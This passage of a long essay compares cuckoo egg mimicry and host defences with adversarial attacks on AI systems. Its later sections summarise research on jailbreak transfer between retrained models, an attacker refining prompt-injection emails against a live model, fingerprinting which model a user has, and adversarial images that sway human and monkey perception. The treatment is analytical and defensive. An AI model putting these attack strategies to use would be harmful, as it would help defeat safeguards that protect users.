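Koels had not evolved a different egg to match each host. The largest koel eggs were in the nests of shrikes, which lay the smallest eggs of the three hosts. Koels parasitise more than half of shrike nests without a better match, even though shrikes reject most model eggs. The models were not copies of koel eggs, so shrikes may reject real koel eggs less often.

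The table also fits poorly with a simple version of the lag hypothesis. The house crow is the koel's oldest known host, mentioned in Sanskrit literature from about 375 AD, and the shrike is the most recent known host. Yet the shrike rejects far more eggs. The crow may have less to gain from rejection, since koel chicks often grow up beside the host's own, or the shrike may have evolved its defence against another parasite.

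Some parasitic ants turn a host colony's defences against it. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* explains that a newly mated parasitic queen enters another species' colony and sprays the resident queen with a liquid. The workers then kill their own mother, and the invader takes her place and begins to lay eggs. Nautilus reports that the workers associate the chemical with danger. *Lasius orientalis* does this to *L. flavus*, and *L. umbratus* to *L. japonicus*. Workers that ignored the chemical would be safe from this trick but might fail to attack real threats. The colony also can't learn from the attack, because it has lost its only queen. The 2025 report doesn't establish how often such invasions succeed or whether hosts are evolving a defence.

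### Attackers that search within a lifetime

Cuckoos improve their disguise over generations, but some predators can change a signal during a single attack. *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, climbs onto another spider's web and plucks the silk. The owner relies on vibrations in the web to detect trapped insects. In experiments published in 1993, Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox showed that *Portia* varies its signals until one gets a useful response, such as the owner moving closer. It then repeats that signal until it stops working, and starts varying again. For some familiar prey, it begins with a specific signal instead of finding one by trial and error.

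When a male cicada sings, a receptive female answers with a well-timed click of her wings, and he approaches her. The Australian katydid *Chlorobalius leucoviridis* imitates this click and eats the male when he arrives. David Marshall and Kathy Hill reported in 2009 that it can answer the songs of many species, including some it has never encountered. They suggested that it uses features common to many insect duets. Because one general rule works on many species, the katydid may need little trial and error. This resembles the way an adversarial example can transfer from one AI model to another.

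*Portia* resembles a software attacker that queries its target more closely than a cuckoo does, because a cuckoo can't revise an egg that a host has rejected. *Portia* and the software attacker both send an input, observe the response and use it to choose the next input, without needing to know how the receiver works. The attacker in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiments did this when it rewrote its messages after each failure. Like a software attacker without its own copy of the target, *Portia* has to experiment on the live receiver, which may flee or attack.

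Evolving better responses gives web spiders only limited protection from *Portia*, which adjusts its behaviour during an attack. A web spider that never responded to vibrations would give *Portia* nothing to learn from, but it would also starve. Software defenders have one advantage over spiders and warblers because a company can collect attacks on any of its users and update the system for all of them. If the company notices the attacks, it encounters a rare enemy more often than a single user would.

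### What the biological record leaves out

Biologists mostly study parasites that persist. If a cuckoo lineage tried a host that was good at spotting foreign eggs and soon died out, it probably left nothing to study. Hosts that cuckoos have abandoned are also easy to miss. The Siberian meadow bunting was the cuckoo's main host in Nagano, in central Japan, about 60 years before Nakamura's study, but cuckoos now seldom use it. Takasu and colleagues suggest that the bunting evolved strong rejection of cuckoo eggs and drove its cuckoos into decline. Without the old records, it would look like a bird that cuckoos had never used much.

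Some former hosts can still be recognised because their defence outlasts the parasite. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* notes that some populations living apart from cuckoos still reject many foreign eggs, and that there is ample evidence that all such hosts were parasitised in the past. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the magpies at their two unparasitised sites may be former hosts that escaped in this way. But other hosts reject fewer foreign eggs once cuckoos become rare, as the reed warblers at Wicken Fen did, so a host that escaped long ago may now look like one that was never parasitised.

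Parasites may also choose hosts that perceive poorly. Ausprey and Hauber (2021), in *Host and brood parasite coevolutionary interactions covary with comparative patterns*, compared the eyes of 750 host species with those of 1,985 non-hosts. Hosts had smaller eyes on average, even after allowing for body size and ancestry. The two groups overlapped a great deal, and a correlation can't show that parasites choose hosts for their poor eyesight. But if they do, hosts are a biased sample for judging how good perception can become.

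Other gaps in the record hide successful exploitation. A parasite that destroys its host population may leave as little trace as one that fails, and a very good mimic can fool biologists as well as its host. *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (Myrmecological News Blog, 2026) describes how hobbyists discovered the ants' trick by watching captive colonies closely. The two kinds of gap bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

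The record can therefore show that exploitation persists, in the house crow's case for at least 1,600 years, but it can't show that every receiver is exploited or how often exploitation occurs. About 27% of the species in Ausprey and Hauber's broad sample were hosts, but that figure doesn't measure how many nests of each species were parasitised. The non-hosts could include birds that defeated a parasite, birds that nest where no parasite can reach and birds that no parasite has ever tried to fool.

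## Signatures and passwords: making the forger's task harder

A host species can make forgery harder without seeing any better if each female lays eggs that look different from her neighbours'. Biologists call these individually distinctive markings signatures. A cuckoo can copy the typical egg of a species, but any one cuckoo egg can match only some females' eggs. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured how much this variation protects a host whose parasite has evolved almost perfect copies.

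### The drongo and the African cuckoo

The African cuckoo specialises in one host, the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays a single type all her life. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range. Even the researchers at the study site in southern Zambia sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

Lund and colleagues calculated that a drongo could not tell the average colours of cuckoo and drongo eggs apart. Only one of four measures of pattern differed significantly between the species. It combined how much of the shell the markings covered with how they were spread. The researchers then used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. It assigned 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs to the right species, when guessing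 would get half right. A similar analysis of a less accurate mimic, the cuckoo finch, and its host, the tawny-flanked prinia, got 87.2% and 72.7% right.

The researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, to stand in for a cuckoo's. The owners rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38. The researchers chose eggs that resembled the clutch whenever they could, so this rate does not reflect natural rejection. With randomly chosen eggs, they would have expected only about 10 acceptances, too few to work out what drives the decision. Drongos threw out an egg of their own in six of the experiments, and in four of those they kept the foreign one.

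The overall difference in pattern, calculated from five measurements, predicted rejection slightly better than separate features did, but it explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' responses. Lund and colleagues used it to simulate cuckoos laying at random, pairing cuckoo and drongo eggs 1,000 times, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. If every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg and every drongo the average drongo egg, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. The sample contained only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, so the 93.7% is approximate. The gap between the two rates is more reliable, since both come from the same eggs and the same model of drongo behaviour.

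### What the drongo knows

No receiver can detect an indistinguishable forgery, but drongos apparently reject most eggs from a cuckoo species whose eggs are nearly indistinguishable from their own. They manage this because each female can compare an egg with the rest of her clutch, which a cuckoo cannot match in advance.

Suppose drongos and cuckoos lay the same k types of egg, all equally common in each species. A museum curator who didn't know which nest an egg came from could only guess which species laid it, because the total variation distance (TV) between the two species' eggs is 0. A drongo, however, knows which type she lays. Her own eggs are always that type, while a cuckoo egg laid at random matches it with probability 1/k, so for her the TV is 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 with ten types.

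The variety in drongo eggs protects drongos about as well as ten completely distinct egg types would. In the imaginary population with one type of egg, drongos would accept about 64% of cuckoo eggs. If real drongos accepted 64% of eggs of their own type and rejected all others, ten types would bring acceptance down to 6.4%, close to the predicted 6.3%. Variety doesn't help a drongo that receives a cuckoo egg matching its own by chance, because the two can still be indistinguishable.

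The calculation also assumes that cuckoos don't seek out nests where their eggs match the host's. An African cuckoo can't change her egg, but she might be able to choose a nest with matching eggs, as the cuckoos that parasitise Daurian redstarts seem to do. A cuckoo that always found a matching drongo would succeed about ten times as often as one that laid at random. Any visitor to the nest can see an egg's signature, so it protects the owner only from a forger that can't use what she sees.

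### A low success rate can be enough

If an African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, drongos should accept 1.26 of them on average. Only 20.2% of drongo nests at the site survive, which leaves 0.25 fledglings per female per year, or about two over a life of eight or nine years. A common cuckoo that laid as many eggs would produce about 5.4 fledglings a year.

The African cuckoo nevertheless remains fairly common in sub-Saharan Africa. A defence that stops 94% of attempts therefore does not necessarily end exploitation, because the parasite only has to replace itself. Two fledglings per female is barely enough, since both would have to survive and breed. Lund and colleagues suggest that drongos at their site may be unusually good at rejecting eggs, and that cuckoos from elsewhere may keep up the local numbers.

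The true rejection rate may also be lower than predicted. The researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 nests. If drongos had accepted all of these eggs, and they accept only 6.3%, cuckoos must have laid an average of nearly three eggs per drongo nest. Some of the eggs were presumably awaiting rejection, which would lower that estimate.

### More varied eggs or a sharper eye

Two hosts of the cuckoo finch in the same part of Zambia defend themselves differently. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, measured how much eggs differ between females of each species and how different a foreign egg had to be before the host rejected it. The first two rows of the table use the same scale, which combines colour, brightness and pattern.

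| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two females' eggs | 0.651 | 0.381 |
| Difference exceeded by three quarters of rejected eggs | 0.467 | 0.283 |
| Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs | 49% | 52% |

The prinia's eggs vary more than the cisticola's, but it is worse at telling foreign eggs from its own, and the two species should reject about the same share of parasitic eggs. The cisticola's figure is based on only seven cuckoo finch eggs, so the similarity could be due to chance. A third species, the rattling cisticola, falls between them on both measures. None of its 211 breeding records at the site includes a cuckoo finch egg, and Spottiswoode and Stevens think it may be a former host that defeated the parasite.

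Varied eggs are hardest to forge when their features vary independently. The colour of a prinia's egg is a poor predictor of the size of its markings, so a cuckoo finch has to match each feature separately. Five independent features with three values each would give 243 combinations. But a female's own eggs must also look alike to serve as a signature, and the two requirements seem to conflict. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* reports that, among parasitised species in two African bird families, those with less predictable combinations of features had less consistent clutches.

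Parasites keep host eggs varied by making common types riskier to lay. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled a host species and a cuckoo species that can each lay four types of egg, white or blue and plain or spotted. In their example, hosts accept 80% of cuckoo eggs that match their own, 10% of those that differ in colour or spots, and 1% of those that differ in both. If all the birds in both species laid the same type, hosts would accept 80% of cuckoo eggs. If all four types were equally common in both species, hosts would accept about 25%.

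A rare host type does well in this model because few cuckoos match it. As it spreads, the cuckoo eggs that match it spread too, and another host type gains the advantage. If mutation is frequent enough, the four types settle at equal frequencies. If mutation is very rare, one type dominates for long periods before another replaces it, so hosts can lose most of their protection for many generations. Egg variety can also fade once it stops being useful. Spottiswoode and Stevens note that village weavers introduced to places without their parasitic cuckoo now lay less varied eggs, perhaps because the same colour best protects all their eggs from the sun.

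Vertebrate immune systems vary both the signatures they recognise and the receptors that recognise them. Proteins that display molecular fragments to immune cells differ between individuals, which gives each body a signature that pathogens have trouble matching. Each body also makes its own antibodies and T-cell receptors by shuffling and mutating stretches of DNA. *Looking outside the box* credits this process with an enormous diversity of recognition. A pathogen that evades one person's receptors will meet a different set in the next person.

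### The fairy-wren's password

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, may teach their young a password. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays in their nests, and its chick throws out the wrens' eggs or young. In *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) found that female wrens call to their eggs and that the chicks' begging calls later contain parts of the mother's call. In *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, Yong (2012) describes the call as a two-second trill that the female gives about every four minutes from the ninth day of incubation. The chicks reuse one note of it, which differs between broods.

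To test whether chicks inherit the note, the researchers swapped eggs between nests (22, according to Smithsonian Magazine). The swapped chicks sounded more like their foster mothers than their genetic mothers, which is good evidence that they learn the note in the egg. When the researchers played recorded begging calls to adult wrens, the adults responded more to calls from chicks hatched in their own nest than to those of other wren chicks or cuckoos.

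Cuckoo chicks don't produce the note, possibly because the cuckoo lays late in the wrens' incubation. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link*, wren embryos have five days to learn it and cuckoo embryos have two. But scientists aren't sure why cuckoos fail, according to Science News' *Birds have clever solution for a cuckoo conundrum*. An inability to hear inside the egg seems unlikely. In *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2021) found that embryos of all five species they tested, including quail and penguins, reacted to calls and reacted less as the calls went on, although none was a cuckoo.

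This resembles authentication, which checks for a secret or credential that a forger lacks instead of judging by appearance. The wren mother shares the secret with her young before the impostor can learn it. She also sets the standard herself, so a cuckoo in her first nest can't corrupt it, which is the danger Lotem saw in learning from a first brood.

The password is an imperfect defence, though. Naomi Langmore found in 2003 that fairy-wrens abandon only about 40% of nests that contain a lone cuckoo chick. Colombelli-Négrel and her team saw very little parasitism during their study, so they couldn't measure how many cuckoos the note exposes. Anything in the nest during the lessons can hear the note, so a cuckoo might learn it if its egg were laid earlier or if it learned faster.

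A cuckoo chick can also find a call that works by trial and error. Langmore, Maurer and colleagues, in *Socially acquired host-specific mimicry and the evolution of host races*, moved bronze-cuckoo eggs to the nests of thornbills, another host. The chicks first called like wren chicks, then varied the call, guided by their foster parents' responses, and soon sounded like thornbill chicks. *Portia* does much the same with web spiders. The cuckoos were matching the general call of a species, which is easier than finding the call particular to one nest, but a general match may be all they need. Noh, Gloag and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect mimicry of host begging calls by a brood parasitic cuckoo*, mention that fairy-wrens reject Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo less often than the shining bronze-cuckoo, which sounds less like their young.

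### One model, millions of users

An AI company usually runs the same weights for a very large number of users, so an attack that fools one user's copy will probably fool the rest. In this respect, the copies are like a bird species with only one type of egg. An attacker with an ordinary account can also practice on exactly the model the victims use.

A company could instead train several models separately. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much this changes a model's weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. The researchers started with 75 small language models, three for each of 25 collections of text, trained with different random starting weights and data order. They made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training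 with the examples in different orders, for a total of 150. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Success of one model's best attacks on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Training text only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
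| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column shows how often the most successful tenth of prompts on one model worked on the other, as a percentage of their success on the first. Retraining from a new random start changed which prompts worked, and the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in only 27% of pairs. But the top tenth of prompts still worked 93% as often on the other model, so retraining gives a defender little protection for the effort.

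These models had at most a billion parameters, and the prompts came from public collections. Attacks fitted closely to one model's quirks might transfer less well. But the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker refined against one company's model also worked well on other companies' models.

Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of prompt that broke five models and measured the overlap between each pair, where 0 means no shared weak regions and 1 means identical ones. The overlap was 0.53 to 0.69 for pairs from different makers and 0.48 to 0.55 for pairs among the three Anthropic models.

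Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose measuring the variety in a group of models by the smallest number of inputs that together break a chosen share of them. The group's score is that number divided by the total number of models. For 20 models and a target of breaking them all, the score is 0.05 if one input is enough and 1 if every model needs its own.

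In one study, researchers trained groups of neural networks to read handwritten digits. It took more attacks to break a group with varied designs and training methods than a group that differed only in starting weights. They then trained 20 of the varied networks further on labels from a single teacher network. After that, fewer attacks were enough to break 85% of the group, although each network was about as hard to break individually as before. They report a similar loss of variety in groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model. Companies that train their models on a rival's outputs may therefore be copying the weaknesses of the rival's model.

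Even a perfect score only multiplies the attacker's work by the number of models. That matters a great deal to a cuckoo, which lays one type of egg for life, but a software attacker who can find one attack automatically can probably find 20.

### Random choice and voting

A company with several models can also pick one at random for each input (a randomised classifier) or let them all vote (an ensemble). Suppose three models decide whether to accept a message, and an attacker has a fake that fools some of them. The table gives the chance that the fake gets through.

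| Models fooled | Random choice | Majority vote | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring all three models to accept a message is the safest rule, but it also rejects the most genuine messages. If each model wrongly rejects 3% of them, the group rejects up to 9%. Each of the three rules fails against a fake that fools every model, and an attacker who has copies of the models can search for one by following the gradient of their average score.

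Random choice has a further weakness against an attacker who can try again. If a fake succeeds with probability a and each attempt gets a fresh draw, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 87% of the time. Randomising helps most when a failed attempt exposes the attacker or blocks further attempts.

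The company could instead give each user a fixed model, much as each drongo has her own type of egg. Repeating the same attack on one user would then be less useful, but the attacker might find out which model the user has. Chang and colleagues identified a model's original training run among 75 candidates 98% of the time, using 20 responses to each of 50 random prompts, or 1,000 queries in total. An attacker who could send that many queries would be like a cuckoo that inspects the nest before laying.

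### A secret that stays secret

Egg patterns, wren notes and a model's private quirks protect their owners only while forgers can't observe and copy them. Cryptography provides a secret that its owner can use in public without revealing it. In one common method, two parties share a random key K. The sender of a message m calculates a short tag,

t = F(K, m),

and sends it with the message. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Everybody may know the function F. Its design makes it infeasible to work out K, or the right tag for a new message, even after seeing many messages with their tags. A forger who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸.

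Digital signatures work similarly but use a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so the recipient doesn't have to keep a secret. Unlike a drongo's egg pattern, which can be copied to make a usable forgery, a digital signature changes with every message and fails the check if it is copied onto another one. An attacker can still resend the original message, so systems usually include a date or serial number and refuse duplicates.

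Keys are also easy to replace. A company whose key has leaked can issue a new one in seconds, and the old key becomes worthless once everyone stops accepting it. A drongo keeps the same egg pattern for life, even if that pattern has become common among cuckoos, and a company that replaces a leaked model with a newly trained one may still be vulnerable to most of the same attacks.

A credential can establish whether an instruction to an AI agent came from its user. Ordinary software should verify the credential, because a model that only reads that a credential is valid could accept a false report. The keys must also be issued safely. If an attacker registers a key in the user's name, the agent will trust the attacker from then on, like a host bird that learned to recognize its eggs from a clutch containing a cuckoo's egg.

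Credentials don't make a message true, and they help little with strangers. A valid signature on an unfamiliar web page shows who published it, which is of limited use to an agent with no reason to trust or distrust the publisher. Many things a receiver must recognise cannot carry a credential. A camera can sign its pictures to prove that nobody altered them afterwards, but the signature is just as valid if someone stuck a misleading pattern on the object before it was photographed.

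## Whether human vision is an exception

Most objects cannot carry a credential, so a receiver has to recognise them by how they look. Many researchers take human vision as proof that a receiver can do this reliably. People looking at a photograph altered to fool a neural network usually still see what the original showed. The brain is a physical recognition system, so if it resists these attacks, robust perception must be possible, and engineers might be able to reproduce it.

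Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would show that a similar mechanism is possible in machines. If it could not, they say, researchers should perhaps put less effort into making models robust and more into building systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not robust.

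Nautilus' *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology* describes a network with filters and random noise modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, which was four times as accurate on adversarial images as a standard network. Training on adversarial examples still worked better against the kinds of attack used in the training. The computer scientist Zico Kolter doubted that anyone understood the brain well enough to build a resistant system from it.

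Attackers haven't tried as hard to fool people as to fool machines, because nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain. The argument from human vision tacitly assumes that they have. A common image size in this research is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An attacker who estimated the gradient from a person's answers, changing one number at a time, would need at least 150,528 answers for a single step. At one answer every two seconds, that would take about 84 hours, and real answers are far too noisy to reveal such small effects. Cleverer methods need fewer answers, but they still leave the attacker at an enormous disadvantage.

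Researchers design attacks on artificial networks and test whether the attacks also work on people. An attack that works reveals a human weakness, but one that fails means either that people are robust or that the network was a poor stand-in for human vision.

Some of the experiments limit the largest change to any pixel value (the max norm), on a scale of 0 to 255. Others limit the Euclidean size of the whole change, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The table converts between the two measures for 224-by-224-pixel images. The estimate of the typical difference between two photographs comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

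| Change | Euclidean size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 2 levels | 3 |
| Every value by 16 levels | 24 |
| Every value by 32 levels | 49 |
| One typical photograph to another | 130 |
| Every pixel from black to white | 388 |

### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed and colleagues designed image perturbations to fool ten neural networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They showed the perturbed images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and had them choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which is visible but generally doesn't change what a person with unlimited time thinks the image shows.

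Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed this experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the perturbations the right way up than upside down.

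In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to label it "cat" or "dog". They chose the animal the attacker intended more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. The brain has many feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked, and these may correct the error given enough time. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be found using such networks. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

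### Small nudges, unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. In one of three such experiments, each with about 390 people, participants saw two copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, which looked more like a truck.

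With changes of just 2 levels, people chose the copy the attacker intended 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. These are the rates we would expect if the perturbation determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's, and a coin toss determined the rest.

The effect on humans was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. It could occur without anyone mistaking an omelette for a cat. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even when the change was 16 levels. The experiment shows that human vision picks up some of the same signal that fools networks, but it doesn't show that the signal makes people misperceive the photograph.

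Forced-choice experiments can also make people and networks look more alike than they are. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people could often pick the label a network gave to a strange image. One of the images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labels it a volcano with high confidence. A person might pick "volcano" from a list only because nothing else on it is orange. Dujmović and colleagues therefore used "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, because they fit the curve about as well. They argue that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

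The evidence of human weakness would be stronger if people confidently misperceived a clear photograph even when they had enough time and the right answer was available.

### Sensitive neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked a monkey's brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They used a robust network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples, to design images intended to change the response at each site. After each day's recording, they retrained the network on the monkey's responses and designed new images. For image changes with a Euclidean size of 1, the attack was 2.7 times as strong on the sixth day as on the second, so a better model of the brain can make an attack on it much stronger.

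For changes of the same size, the monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks, even though Guo and colleagues had exact gradients for the networks and only an approximate model of the monkey. A change of about 2.5 was enough to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its most preferred. People asked to detect changes of size 1 were right 51% of the time, and chance was 50%.

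Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended this to three macaques. Nearly invisible changes to photographs could strongly activate one chosen neural site while mostly sparing its neighbours. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the photograph, and the altered photographs raised its average to 514. The method also worked on image sequences that imitated what an animal sees as it looks around a scene. But each image needed its own perturbation, so an attacker outside the laboratory would have to know what the animal was about to see.

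Neither study tested what the monkeys perceived. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors of individual neurons by combining the responses of many. Gaziv and colleagues lean towards something like the second view, because almost identical images seemed to produce very different patterns of activity. If so, perception could be robust even though individual neurons are sensitive to small changes in an image.

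### Redirecting what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had already tested what people report seeing in 2023, using robust networks to design the images. They showed 119 people photographs for 200 milliseconds, without the flashing patterns, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Their main results are for changes with a Euclidean size of 30, less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. Random changes of that size don't seem to affect what people recognise.

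After the images were perturbed, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. At the same size, perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category. Earlier attempts to fool people therefore failed in large part because of the networks they used.

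The effect was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which counts against the idea that feedback in the brain soon corrects the error. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and the participants didn't rate their confidence.

Some of these answers also may not have been mistakes. Guo and colleagues point out that, with a Euclidean budget above 20, an attacker can fool people simply by pasting another object into the picture. The attacks of 2023 were subtler, but they often added recognisable features of the new category. Someone who says "dog" on seeing a frog with a dog's face worked into its skin is wrong about what the camera photographed, but arguably right about what the picture now shows. Waiting for a cuckoo's egg to hatch shows what it is, but an altered photograph has no such test independent of human judgement. Elsayed and colleagues warned that studies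 of people with unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

The same difficulty may arise with smaller changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a defence in which one network receives an image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from several of its layers. Attacks of at most 8 levels that fooled the defence also changed what people saw "not infrequently". This was an informal observation, not an experiment with participants.

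### How good are the stand-ins?

Robust networks match human perception better than standard ones do, but still poorly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust networks confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with no time limit.

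Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, even on pictures that all ten of their viewers had classified the same way. The majority choice of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' poor result came partly from the test's design, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagreed, so their scores on the same pictures had to average 50%. But one network could still have matched people almost every time if the others had done badly, and no network came close to that.

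The result means that robust networks probably lack many human weaknesses. It doesn't overturn the 2023 experiment, because a network can share some human weaknesses without having the same category boundaries.

The same four networks agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks. A network therefore looks much more reliable when it is not the target. People have had that advantage in nearly all of these experiments, since nobody designed the images for a particular person's brain. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because they are so hard to target.

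Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, took a step towards targeting individuals. They collected 116,715 judgements of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people and tuned a separate network to each person's answers. These networks predicted individual answers about 5 percentage points better than one tuned to the whole group. They then used pairs of the individual networks to design digits that two people would read differently, and these digits worked significantly better than a random baseline. But a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 has no correct reading, so neither person was wrong. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies a similar method to faces with uncertain expressions.

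### An adversary that learns to steer choices

Outside vision, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested people against an adversary that adapted to them. Players repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make players favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game.

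The researchers trained a network to imitate 484 earlier players, then trained the adversary against the imitation. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them.

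The players saw every face correctly. The adversary steered them by controlling which rewards they discovered, so better eyesight would not have helped. The 70% figure measures how far it moved their choices, not how much they lost. Similar adversaries worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a game of social exchange. An adversary can evidently steer people by using a model trained on human behaviour as a stand-in, when it also gets continual feedback from the people themselves.

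### Robust, more robust or untested

The evidence suggests that humans are robust to only some perturbations. People resist those designed using standard networks, especially when they have time to look. But moderate changes designed using robust networks redirected most of people's reports of what they saw, and only some of those reports can be excused because the picture had really changed.

The claim that people withstand small changes that fool machines has much better support. The gap between people and standard networks is large in every comparison, but robust networks come much closer to people. In the 2023 experiment, when the attack was designed using a different network, people needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did to produce the same disruption. Gaziv and colleagues treat their measurements of human sensitivity as lower bounds, so attacks designed using a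 better stand-in for human vision could narrow or close the gap.

The claim that no capable attacker has tested human vision is the best supported of the three. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their daily cycle of attack and retraining with people's answers instead of a monkey's neurons. A convincing version would use clear photographs, unlimited viewing and confidence ratings, and would refine each attack on the person it targets. If people still named the photographs correctly after weeks of this, the argument from human vision would be much stronger.

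So far, human vision is better evidence that fooling inputs can be hard to find than that they don't exist. People may seem robust partly because nobody can copy a brain and practise attacks on it. An AI model whose weights are public would lack that protection even if it saw exactly as well as a person.

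## Theorems that say adversarial examples must exist

A failed attack doesn't settle whether fooling inputs exist, so some researchers have tried to prove that they exist for every possible classifier, which would include human brains as well as neural networks. Most of the proofs rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny. If the set of a classifier's errors is not tiny, almost every input is therefore near an error. These results are theorems with stated conditions, unlike Arak and Enquist's case for hidden preferences.

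### From a few errors to nearly every input

Suppose each input is a list of n independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. How far is a typical input from the nearest error?

The simplest case is a classifier that errs whenever the first number is below −2.33, which happens 1% of the time. An input whose first number is −1 is then 1.33 away from an error, because changing that one number is enough. The inputs within ε of an error are those whose first number is below −2.33 + ε, and their share is

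Φ(−2.33 + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a number from the bell curve falls below t. This share is 50% at ε = 2.33 and about 99% at ε = 4.65.

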